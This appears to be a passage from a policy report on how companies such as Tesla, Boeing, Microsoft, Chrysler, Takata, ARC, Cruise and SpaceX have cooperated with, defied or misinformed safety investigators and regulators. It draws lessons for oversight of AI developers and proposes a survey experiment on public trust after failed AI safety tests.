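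No survey separates the effect of a public dispute from that of the failure behind it. Even polls taken just before and just after the AstraZeneca statement could not have done so, because Germany, France and Italy had suspended the vaccine a week earlier over reports of blood clots, and news about the clots continued throughout the month. American regulators never authorised the vaccine, so there is no American record of people accepting or refusing it.

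The effect of public conflict on trust is even harder to isolate in the case of Boeing and the FAA. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Anyone who lost confidence in the company or the regulator afterwards could have been reacting to the deaths, to what emerged about the FAA's approval of the aircraft, or to later quarrels between Boeing and accident investigators. Lower trust would have been a sensible response to the first two even without the quarrels. A survey question about whether flying is safe does not measure trust in the FAA, since people may think that pilots and airlines keep them safe despite a weak regulator.

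Polls about AI are even harder to interpret. A question about trust in "the government" to oversee AI companies mixes views of the governing party, the legislature and agencies that few respondents could name. Someone may distrust a president and still believe a test result from a technical institute. People may also distrust the government for opposite reasons, some because they think it will be too lenient with developers and others because they think it will hold developers back.

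An experiment could separate the effect of a public quarrel on trust from the effect of a failed safety test. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people trust a developer and 60% trust an AI safety institute. A model then fails a safety test, the developer attacks the institute for months, and trust falls to 40% for the developer and 50% for the institute. If, in an experiment, 43% of people who read only about the failed test trust the developer and 51% trust the institute, the quarrel explains 3 of the developer's 20 lost points and 1 of the institute's 10.

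Researchers could run an inexpensive survey experiment on how these disputes affect public trust. All participants would read that a model had failed a safety institute's test. Each would then read one of three randomly assigned responses: the developer accepted the result, disputed it and published its data, or called the institute biased. Participants would rate their trust in both organisations, then rate it again after learning whether independent experts had upheld the result. The comparison would show whether people distinguish a reasoned objection from an attack on motives, and whether an institute that proves to be right recovers the trust it lost.

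## Accident investigators and firms that speak out of turn

A firm that signs a party agreement with the NTSB may have to keep quiet about an accident for a year or more. In return, its engineers work alongside the investigators and see the evidence as it comes in. Tesla broke its agreement in 2018 and left the inquiry, while Boeing broke its agreement in 2024 but apologised and stayed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American body loosely modelled on the NTSB, issued a damning report on Microsoft without a similar dispute, but lost all its members within a year of the report.

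### What a party agreement requires

According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has a staff of about 400 and handles some 2,500 cases a year, four-fifths of them in aviation. It manages this by borrowing experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. By law, the FAA is a party to every aviation inquiry. The NTSB chooses most of the others and treats their participation as a privilege it can withdraw.

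Each participant signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. A firm that signs may not withhold anything relevant from the NTSB or send lawyers, insurers or anyone preparing for litigation to the investigation. Its engineers need the lead investigator's approval before they pass what they learn to colleagues outside the inquiry. Until the NTSB adopts its final report, the firm may not publish findings or offer any opinion or analysis of the accident.

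The firm can still object in private. Its engineers sign their group's notes from the accident scene and can write their disagreements on them, and they comment on a draft of the factual report. The firm can also propose its own explanation of the accident. The NTSB publishes this with the rest of the evidence, but NTSB staff do the analysis alone. The firm can warn operators of its products about a danger once the lead investigator has approved the text.

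The NTSB cannot fine a firm that breaks these terms. The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, allows only "sanctions, including loss of party status". Expulsion also releases the firm from its promise to keep quiet, so it is poorly suited to punishing a firm for talking.

### Tesla and the Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot drifted out of its lane in Mountain View, California, entered the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died in hospital. An earlier crash had wrecked the shock-absorbing guard in front of the barrier, and nobody had repaired it, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*.

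Four days later, Tesla announced that it would share no more details until the investigation was over, out of respect for Huang's privacy and his family. Korosec records that Tesla broke this promise three days later by disclosing that Autopilot had been on and that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash. On 6 April, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. The NTSB (2018) wrote in a letter the following week that Sumwalt had raised the earlier breach and explained that the agency typically expels parties that break the rules, and that Musk had said Tesla wanted to stay.

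Within five days, Tesla blamed Huang for the accident. Its statement, which Fortune (2018) reprinted, said that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that he had not been paying attention, despite the car's warnings. Huang's family had just hired a law firm. Sumwalt called Musk again on the evening of Wednesday 11 April and told him that Tesla was being removed from the investigation.

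Tesla said it had left voluntarily, but it gave conflicting dates. Late on Wednesday it announced that it had withdrawn "today", and on Thursday it said it had withdrawn on Tuesday. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, concluded that Tesla had withdrawn to pre-empt its removal, which fits Sumwalt's letter better than Tesla's second account does. Tesla lost its place in the investigation either way, but expulsion deters less if a firm can present it as a resignation on principle.

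Tesla argued that staying silent would harm safety, because people who heard only that Autopilot had been on in a fatal crash would think it dangerous, when in its view the system prevented crashes. It cited one death for every 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware, against one for every 86 million miles in all American vehicles. That comparison cannot show Autopilot's effect on safety, because it includes miles driven with Autopilot switched off and compares fairly new, expensive cars with all vehicles on the road.

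Blaming Huang also did little to protect anyone else. A warning that Autopilot might steer into a barrier where the road divides would have been more useful to other owners, and the party agreement included a procedure for sending one.

Tesla had a better case on fairness. It complained that the NTSB gave the media incomplete information while forbidding Tesla to reply. The agreement does let the NTSB publish verified facts during an inquiry, and Tesla expected this one to take one to two years. Lawyers for a victim's family are not parties, so they can say what they like. This is a real disadvantage for a firm expecting a lawsuit, and the chance to file proposed findings with the NTSB does not let the firm respond to news coverage as it appears.

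The two sides kept working together to some extent. Tesla promised to keep giving the NTSB technical help, and Sumwalt, in his letter, kept the company in two other investigations, into a crash in Culver City and a battery fire in Lake Forest. The NTSB also had performance data from Huang's car.

Its final report found fault with both the car and the driver. Autopilot steered into the wedge because of the system's limitations. Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied on Autopilot too much. Tesla's method of checking whether drivers were paying attention was ineffective, which contributed to the crash. Tesla had offered Huang's inattention as the whole explanation, but it was only one of the causes.

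### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB addressed its new recommendations to regulators, a standards organisation and phone makers, but none to Tesla. It had already written to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that the agency had asked Tesla to limit its automated systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to Musk that the other five had replied and Tesla had not, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

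Tesla had not answered the 2017 letter before its dispute with investigators, so its expulsion did not start the silence, though it may have prolonged it.

The NTSB's best hope of changing Autopilot was NHTSA, the car regulator. The NTSB asked NHTSA to assess whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA (2020) replied that it had not found that a defect investigation was warranted, and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation. It also asked the NTSB to close an older recommendation, that NHTSA verify whether carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions, because it thought a single test for every system was impractical. For the other seven recommendations, it described its research and committees and asked the NTSB to accept that for now.

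NHTSA later investigated, as its *ODI Resume* (2024) records. Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

Nothing in NHTSA's 2020 reply suggests that Tesla's attack had made the NTSB's advice easier to ignore. NTSB recommendations often meet resistance without any such attack. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in 2025, the NTSB judged the FAA's answers to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). In 2017 the NTSB had also asked for rules on what data partly automated cars must record. Its *Partial Automation Investigations* still lists the lack of such rules among the problems in a fatal 2024 crash in Philadelphia, which involved Ford's system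 rather than Tesla's.

### Boeing's press briefing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets, and somebody closed it the next day without the four bolts that held it in place.

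Boeing's procedures required a record of this work, but nobody made one, so no inspector checked the plug. Michigan Public (2025) reported that, seventeen months after the accident, investigators still did not know who had put the plug back. The NTSB's power to subpoena a company's documents does not help if the company never wrote them.

In March 2024 the NTSB warned Boeing to protect information from the door plug inquiry. On 18 June Boeing's chief engineer said a separate 737 incident, an unusual rolling motion on a Southwest Airlines flight, had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing". The NTSB was also investigating that incident and had not ruled out either cause. On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, gave reporters unpublished information about the door plug at a long-planned press briefing and speculated about the cause.

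Two days later, the NTSB (2024) complained to Boeing's chief executive that part of this information was either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB. The second possibility would be more serious, because Boeing would have told journalists something it had not told the investigators, and a firm's duty not to withhold evidence matters more to an inquiry than its duty not to talk. The NTSB also objected that Lund had presented the inquiry as a search for the person who did the work, when its purpose was to find the cause.

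The NTSB considered expelling Boeing but chose lesser sanctions, which it set out in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information the NTSB was gathering. The NTSB would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing in August, where it could not question anyone, unlike the other parties. The NTSB also reported the breach to the Justice Department, which was examining whether Boeing had violated a 2021 settlement over its dealings with the FAA before two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

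These sanctions fit the offence better than expulsion would have. Boeing lost most of the benefits of being a party but kept all the duties, including the duty to stay silent. Tesla's removal, by contrast, had freed it to argue its case in public, which was what mattered most to Tesla. The NTSB could still expel Boeing for a further breach, so the sanctions gave it the kind of intermediate step that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for regulators.

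Boeing apologised the same day. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* quotes a spokesperson expressing regret that some comments had "overstepped the NTSB's role as the source of investigative information". The company said it had meant to make its own responsibility clear, and it promised to answer the NTSB's questions.

Boeing had more reason than Tesla to back down. The NTSB had been investigating accidents to Boeing's aircraft for decades and would continue to, which in Scholz's model gives a firm a strong motive to cooperate. Prosecutors were also reading Boeing's statements. Tesla was a party to only a few NTSB inquiries and was facing a lawsuit in which money depended on who was blamed for the crash. Two cases are not enough to establish which of these differences mattered, or whether the companies acted differently because different people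 ran them.

Boeing's apology did not visibly soften the NTSB's findings. In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems in recording the removal of parts. Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* lists the main recommendations to Boeing, which include redesigning the plug for new aircraft and retrofitting those in service.

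### How often the NTSB expels a party

Between 2009 and 2018 the NTSB expelled at least five organisations from four investigations.

| Year | Expelled | Accident | What it had done in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Air traffic controllers' union | Mid-air collision over the Hudson River | Said the NTSB had made a mistake about a controller |
| 2013 | Rail union | Metro-North train derailment | Interpreted evidence at a press conference and in interviews |
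| 2014 | UPS and its pilots' union | Cargo plane crash in Birmingham, Alabama | Each gave its own analysis before the NTSB had met to decide the cause |
| 2018 | Tesla | Mountain View car crash | Blamed the driver |

Expulsion is uncommon but not extraordinary when compared with the few major accidents each year that make the national news. Four cases in ten years is a tiny share of all investigations, which number 2,500 a year, but that comparison is less fair because most of those accidents get no national coverage and the parties have little reason to hold a press conference. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal called removals rare, in a passage that NPR's *NTSB* quotes. Three of the five organisations were unions, so the rule does not affect only manufacturers.

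Several of the parties that spoke out stood to gain from being first with an explanation. The UPS pilots' union blamed the Birmingham crash on fatigue and called for changes to the rules on cargo pilots' schedules, according to AP's *UPS, pilots’ union barred from air crash probe*. The NTSB called the public comments by both UPS and the union prejudicial to the investigation, according to ATC Network's *NTSB Revokes Party Status of a Union and an Airline*. In the derailment case, the NTSB removed the rail union on the day of its press conference, according to a notice from BLET, another rail union.

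The Hudson River case is awkward for the NTSB because the agency's own statement was disputed. In August 2009 a small plane and a sightseeing helicopter collided, killing nine people. A controller at Teterboro airport in New Jersey was on a personal phone call at the time. The NTSB issued a statement implying that he could have seen the helicopter on his radar and warned the plane's pilot. The controllers' union knew that the helicopter had not appeared on his radar until seven seconds after he handed the plane over to another airport. CBS News' *NTSB to Controllers' Union* reported that union officials spent a weekend trying to get the NTSB to change its account, then held a press conference to demand a retraction.

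The NTSB corrected the statement but still expelled the union. AVweb's *NTSB Clarifies Role Of Teterboro Controller* notes that the correction agreed with what the union's spokesman had been saying. The NTSB still suggested that the controller should have alerted the pilot to other possible conflicts, but the union was right on the point in dispute. NBC Philadelphia's *Air Traffic Controller Vindicated in Hudson Midair Collision* attributes the revision to the union's public pressure. Without that pressure, the NTSB might have made the same correction a few days later, but even a short delay mattered because the national press was blaming the controller for nine deaths.

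This gives some support to Tesla's complaint about fairness. The party agreement is based on the assumption that the NTSB's interim statements are accurate, and it provides no quick public remedy when they are not. The two cases still differ a good deal, because the union challenged one specific claim, with evidence, after trying in private, while Tesla published its own theory of the crash.

### What expulsion costs each side

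In the Mountain View inquiry, Tesla lost early access to the evidence and its role in checking the factual report. Wall Street Journal reporters thought Tesla also risked losing influence over conclusions about one of its signature products. The NTSB lost the daily help of the engineers who knew Autopilot best. It kept the car's data, a promise of technical assistance and the ability to subpoena records, and it still reached a detailed finding that must have been unwelcome to Tesla.

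Tesla probably lost more within the inquiry than the NTSB did. The NTSB's loss is harder to see, because nobody can count the things an engineer would have mentioned without being asked. A subpoena produces only the documents that investigators know to ask for. This loss should be largest when one firm holds nearly all the knowledge of how its product works. Airlines, pilots and the FAA all know a great deal about a Boeing 737, but few people outside Tesla could have explained why Autopilot took that path. Similarly, few people outside an AI developer could explain why its model behaved as it did.

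Expulsion from the inquiry may have helped Tesla's public image. Tesla was free to defend Autopilot until the final report came out, and the agency would not argue back. In the Swedish experiment with the invented energy company, denial protected the firm's reputation for integrity while nobody had ruled on the charge, and Tesla was in that position for a long time. No survey measured how the dispute affected trust in either side, so this is a guess based on a laboratory experiment. A reader who followed the dispute in April 2018 and missed the report would have come away with Tesla's version.

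Expulsion has a mixed record as a deterrent. The NTSB expelled UPS in 2014, but Tesla and Boeing later broke the same rule. These cases show only the failures, because there is no record of which firms kept quiet for fear of expulsion. In most investigations, the parties do keep quiet.

### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious computer intrusions, roughly as the NTSB investigates crashes. Its members were officials and private-sector experts, it reported to the Department of Homeland Security, and it could not compel anyone to cooperate. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) is an account by Jeff Greene, who led the team that drafted the order and later served on the board. He has an interest in the board's reputation, though he is frank about its faults.

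The board's third review concerned a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service in 2023, in which the attackers stole tens of thousands of emails from senior American officials' accounts. Microsoft cooperated with the review. In its March 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft did not attack the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to "Do Security" if they had to choose between security and another priority.

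Greene credits the board with moving one of the world's most valuable companies to act, but Microsoft might have issued the same instruction after the intrusion alone. Some of the stolen emails belonged to the US government, a customer it could not risk alarming. An instruction to staff also doesn't show that the software became safer. Still, the board had no legal powers, and Microsoft helped it and publicly accepted the harsh verdict it published, whereas the NTSB had faced a threat to complain to Congress.

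The board lost its members even though Microsoft had accepted its findings. In January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary ended the memberships of every advisory committee in the department, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. There is no sign that Microsoft or any other reviewed company had asked for this. The board still formally existed because the administration left Biden's executive order in force, but by September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members.

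The dismissals stopped an early-stage review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked nine American telecoms companies. A former member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that successors would probably have to start from scratch, and another said that the board had needed a few years to settle how it investigated. An investigative body can lose that kind of knowledge quickly when its members are dismissed. The NTSB has built up its own over decades, and only Congress could take away its powers, because they are set out in statute.

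The Salt Typhoon review had also made companies wary of sharing information, even without a public fight. Hacked companies were getting help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's cyber defence agency, through which the board made its recommendations. They worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the board, and Greene spent months assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA. His account is one official's impression and doesn't measure how much companies held back, but it suggests that a review can make firms more guarded with any agency that seems close to the reviewer.

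Greene wants to move the board out of CISA and give it a limited power to compel cooperation, subject to outside approval. He expects companies would then seldom resist, so the board would seldom need to use the power. He also advises against starting a review while an intrusion is still under way, because a review distracts the people trying to stop the intrusion and can set companies against the government.

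There was still no board in November 2026, when a series of outages hit Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, complained that the public had only the organisations' own explanations, which might be accurate but were self-serving. Members of Congress had begun proposing replacements that would also cover AI. In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a combined cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

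## Vehicle and aviation regulators facing open refusal

Tesla and Boeing risked little more than their place in an inquiry when they broke with the NTSB. Companies that defy a regulator risk a fine, a recall or the loss of their licence, but some have done so anyway. Chrysler, Takata and ARC Automotive refused to recall products that NHTSA considered defective. Cruise, a robotaxi company, omitted the worst part of a crash from its account to California officials. Tesla has disputed NHTSA's findings for years, and in 2024 SpaceX attacked the FAA, which oversees airlines and licenses rocket launches. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX and worked for the White House in early 2025, so their cases also bear on whether political influence protects a firm.

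### What a manufacturer may lawfully refuse

NHTSA gets most recalls by asking for them. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and may then move to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). It then writes to the manufacturer to request a voluntary recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can publish an initial decision that the product is defective, invite comments, and issue a final decision ordering a recall. A manufacturer that still refuses can make the government prove the defect in court. The agency seldom gets that far, because most manufacturers agree to fix defective parts (Claims Journal, *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts*, 2024).

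A company can legally refuse the request in the letter, so NHTSA cannot fine it for refusing. Any later penalty has to rest on some other breach, such as late reports, missing documents or slow repairs. The refusal may still have prompted the penalty, since the agency chooses whose paperwork to examine, but the official grounds will not show this.

### Chrysler and the Jeep fuel tanks

In June 2013 NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall about 2.7 million older Jeep Grand Cherokees and Liberties. Their fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture them, and the agency linked the design to fires that had killed 51 people. Chrysler announced the next day that it would not comply, and published a rebuttal arguing that the Jeeps had met every standard in force when it built them and were no more dangerous than similar vehicles.

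The refusal lasted two weeks. After its chief executive met the transportation secretary and the head of NHTSA, Chrysler agreed to recall 1.56 million of the Jeeps and fit them with trailer hitches, which give the tank some protection in slower crashes. It offered the other owners an inspection and still denied that the Jeeps were defective. By refusing, Chrysler cut the recall by about 40% and secured a cheap repair, while NHTSA avoided a lawsuit that could have left the Jeeps unrepaired for years.

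In July 2015 the company, by then Fiat Chrysler, signed a consent order covering 23 recalls and about 11 million vehicles. It accepted an independent monitor and a $105 million penalty, NHTSA's largest at the time. Fiat Chrysler admitted that it had repaired vehicles too slowly and had not properly notified owners and the agency. To speed up the Jeep recall, one of the 23, the company had to offer owners money or a favourable trade-in.

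The other 22 recalls could have justified a heavy penalty even without the dispute over Jeeps. NHTSA had also become stricter with automakers in general. In 2014, critics attacked it for missing a deadly ignition-switch defect in General Motors cars. In January 2015, it fined Honda $70 million for failing to report deaths and injuries, although Honda had not publicly refused a recall. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that the FDA also acted faster under such criticism.

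The consent order led Fiat Chrysler to disclose within months that it too had under-reported deaths and injuries for years. In December 2015 the company accepted a further penalty of $70 million.

### Takata's refusal of a national recall

Takata's airbag inflators used ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can break down in heat and humidity, then burn too fast and burst the metal housing, spraying fragments into the car. By late 2014 carmakers had recalled cars mainly in humid parts of the United States, and in November NHTSA demanded a national recall of certain driver's airbags. Takata refused in early December, arguing that the evidence did not support a recall outside the humid regions and that the law let NHTSA order recalls by carmakers but not by suppliers of original parts.

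In February 2015 NHTSA began fining the airbag maker Takata $14,000 a day for not cooperating with its inquiry. Takata had sent the agency a mass of documents without the explanations the agency wanted. In May, Takata accepted that about 34 million inflators were defective. In November it signed a consent order that imposed a $70 million penalty, with up to $130 million more if Takata broke the terms. The order also required Takata to phase out the propellant and work under an independent monitor. Takata admitted that it had known of a defect and had not told the agency in time. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud over false test data it had given carmakers, and went bankrupt.

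The daily fine is the clearest penalty for defiance in any of these cases, because it punished Takata for how it treated the inquiry. But the fine was small. A full year of it would have cost $5.1 million, while Takata agreed to pay $70 million for its violations. The defect has killed 28 people in the United States and injured at least 400, according to NHTSA figures in Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026). A regulator would have closely supervised a company with that record even if the company had agreed to the national recall at once.

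Carmakers still track the remaining inflators. Honda's long-term monitoring found signs of propellant breakdown in a newer type that contains a drying agent. In November 2026, Honda recalled about 811,000 American vehicles, although it knew of no ruptures. The consent order explains only part of this caution, because a carmaker that ignored such a warning after Takata would also face ruinous lawsuits.

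### ARC's inflators, and an order against another company

ARC Automotive, which makes air bag inflators, is the main example of a company that refused a recall request and kept refusing. NHTSA opened its inquiry in July 2015 after two reports of ruptures, according to ARC's answers to the agency. In April 2023 NHTSA wrote that it had "tentatively concluded" that the inflators were defective and asked for a recall. ARC Automotive (2023) rejected the request two weeks later.

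NHTSA linked the fault to one American death and seven injuries. According to Carrier Management (2023), ARC replied that the agency's own estimated failure rate implied less than one new rupture over the next 33 years. Ford, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Hyundai, Kia and Porsche also filed objections. These automakers had an interest in avoiding the recall, but their engineers could also judge the evidence. Challenging a specific estimate in a formal proceeding, as ARC did, can correct a regulator's mistake.

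NHTSA at first pressed on with the case. On 31 May 2023 it issued a Special Order, a legal demand for information, and ARC answered. In September it published an initial decision that the inflators were defective, and in August 2024 a supplementary one that confirmed the finding, explained it in more detail and made sure it covered every affected manufacturer. In December 2024, however, after considering the comments, the agency decided that the case needed more investigation and said it would request more information from ARC, carmakers and the companies that assemble airbags, Fortune (2024) reported. This left the decision to the incoming Trump administration.

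The agency has taken no known public step since that retreat. More than three and a half years after the first request, ARC is still not under an order to recall the inflators, which manufacturers put in an estimated 49 million American cars. Unlike an AI safety institute, though, NHTSA can still demand information from the firm that refused it.

In April 2026 NHTSA did order a recall of airbag inflators, but these came from another company. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, a law firm's briefing, describes inflators made in China and marked DTN60DB that threw large metal fragments at drivers. NHTSA (2026) counted twelve ruptures in the United States, which killed ten people and severely injured two. Unknown importers had probably brought the inflators in illegally. The agency published its initial decision on 6 April, allowed 11 days for comments and issued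 the final order on 29 April. According to NHTSA's final decision, DTN, the company named as the manufacturer, replied that the parts might be counterfeit.

NHTSA took 23 days to order a recall from DTN, which put up little resistance, but after 19 months of argument with ARC it went back to gathering evidence. A selection effect, rather than ARC's resistance, probably explains much of this contrast, because companies are more likely to fight weak cases and the case against ARC was weaker. All twelve known DTN ruptures killed or severely injured someone, and no large carmaker had a reason to defend illegally imported parts. With ARC, the agency had to justify replacing tens of millions of inflators on the basis of a handful of ruptures.

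### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits because it did not fully inform its regulator about a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. The DMV later complained that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise publicly insisted that it had shown officials the whole video.

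Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, concluded that employees had meant to play the full video and rely on it to show officials the dragging. A poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing all of it, and nobody described the dragging to them, though more than 100 employees already knew of it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the DMV. Cruise paid for the report, so its conclusion about intent deserves some caution. Its criticism of Cruise's attitude is more credible, because the company had no reason to want it.

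The later penalties were light. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500. A 2024 consent order with NHTSA cost the company $1.5 million and required fuller crash reports, and a case brought by federal prosecutors over a false crash report cost it another $500,000. The suspension did far more damage because it stopped driverless service in Cruise's home market. The company soon halted its cars elsewhere too. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension probably hastened that decision, but the business had already used more than $10 billion and might have closed anyway.

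The case is the best evidence that a regulator punished a firm for its conduct as well as its product. A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise could change its software to stop a car from pulling over in such a situation. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, it might have faced only a recall and a temporary limit on its fleet. The DMV left the permits of Cruise's rival Waymo in place, so it was not simply turning against driverless cars. But the dragging was alarming in itself, so nobody can be sure how the DMV would have treated Cruise if it had been candid.

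The fuller reports that NHTSA demanded were of limited use because Cruise soon had no robotaxi service to report on. A severe penalty can shut down a business, and the regulator then loses the safety information that business supplied.

### Tesla's quarrels with NHTSA

Tesla usually complies under protest. It told NHTSA that it disagreed with the analysis behind the December 2023 Autopilot recall, but it carried out the recall by updating the cars' software. Musk has publicly objected to calling such updates recalls.

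By late 2024, NHTSA had at least five pending investigations of Tesla, according to a Washington Post article in The Spokesman-Review. Musk then joined the new administration to run the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and regulation. In Wyoming Truth's *How Elon Musk’s Crusade Against Government Could Benefit Tesla*, the technology analyst Daniel Ives predicted "the defanging of a regulatory environment" that had held Tesla back.

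NHTSA nevertheless kept opening cases. By March 2025 it was investigating 2.6 million Teslas over crashes involving a feature that lets drivers move their cars by phone (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Late that year it began to examine whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, breaks traffic laws. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked for the records. In March 2026 the agency upgraded another FSD inquiry, into driving in glare and fog, to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA began an audit of how the company had certified that they met federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

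NHTSA has not always sided against Tesla. In December 2026 it rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration, after finding no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). Tesla had meanwhile announced its own recall of nearly three million vehicles whose doors could be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*).

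These investigations suggest that Musk's position did not shut NHTSA down, though it may still have had an effect. In Heitz and colleagues' EPA data, political ties reduced penalties but not investigations, so the outcomes of these cases will be better evidence of his influence than their number. NHTSA also had fewer people to pursue the cases after losing staff in the cuts of early 2025, including several members of a small team that worked on automated driving.

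NHTSA wanted video and crash data for the traffic-law inquiry by 19 January 2026. Tesla got a five-week extension, then asked for another the day before its deadline and received it the next day, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time* (2026). The extensions added seven weeks in total, which might only reflect how much data NHTSA requested. More seriously, in the inquiry into glare and fog, NHTSA suspected that Tesla was under-reporting crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

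The public sees less crash information than NHTSA does. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) described deaths that appear in federal records only in redacted form. Senator Markey's office wrote to NHTSA that summer, urging it to strengthen its reporting rules and examine Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than a human driver. NHTSA had loosened the reporting rules for crashes involving driver-assistance systems in 2025. The change applied to every carmaker but helped Tesla in particular because it has so many cars with these systems on the road.

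### SpaceX and the FAA fines

On 17 September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed $633,009 in fines against SpaceX over two launches the year before. It sought $350,000 for using an unapproved control room and skipping a required readiness check two hours before launch. The other $283,009, the legal maximum for a single violation, was for using a new fuel facility without approval. The FAA gave SpaceX 30 days to respond and offered it an informal conference with an agency lawyer.

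SpaceX fought the FAA's fines publicly. Musk called them "more lawfare", as Einhorn (2024) reported in *Musk slams FAA fine on SpaceX, threatens to sue for ‘regulatory overreach’*, and announced a lawsuit. The Washington Post later found no sign that SpaceX had filed one. Musk also called for the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, to resign, and SpaceX wrote to Congress denying the violations and complaining that the agency was too slow.

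SpaceX had reasonable grounds to question the approval rule for its fuel facility, but a weak defence against the fine. It asked why the FAA needed to approve a facility that another federal agency, the one in charge of the launch range, had already accepted. The new tanks were about 900 feet from the old ones, at a site SpaceX considered safer for the public. But the FAA's waiver covered only a later crew launch, in August 2023, so SpaceX had still broken its licence on the earlier flight, as Space Explored (2024) explained. The firm could have argued for a simpler rule without calling the fine an abuse of the law.

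The complaint about delay had some merit as well. The FAA's launch office had about 160 staff and took five months on average to process a licence, ProPublica reported, while launches had risen from 26 in 2019 to 157 in 2024. Former officials and members of both parties wanted faster licensing. Hiring more staff would have addressed the delay, unlike an attack on the agency's leadership.

At a confirmation hearing in January 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sean Duffy, the nominee for transportation secretary, to commit to reviewing the penalties, and Duffy agreed. Whitaker left on inauguration day, although his term ran to 2028. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, presents his departure as a result of pressure from Musk. Musk had called for him to leave, but Whitaker's predecessor had also left early, and officials appointed by one president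 often leave when another takes office.

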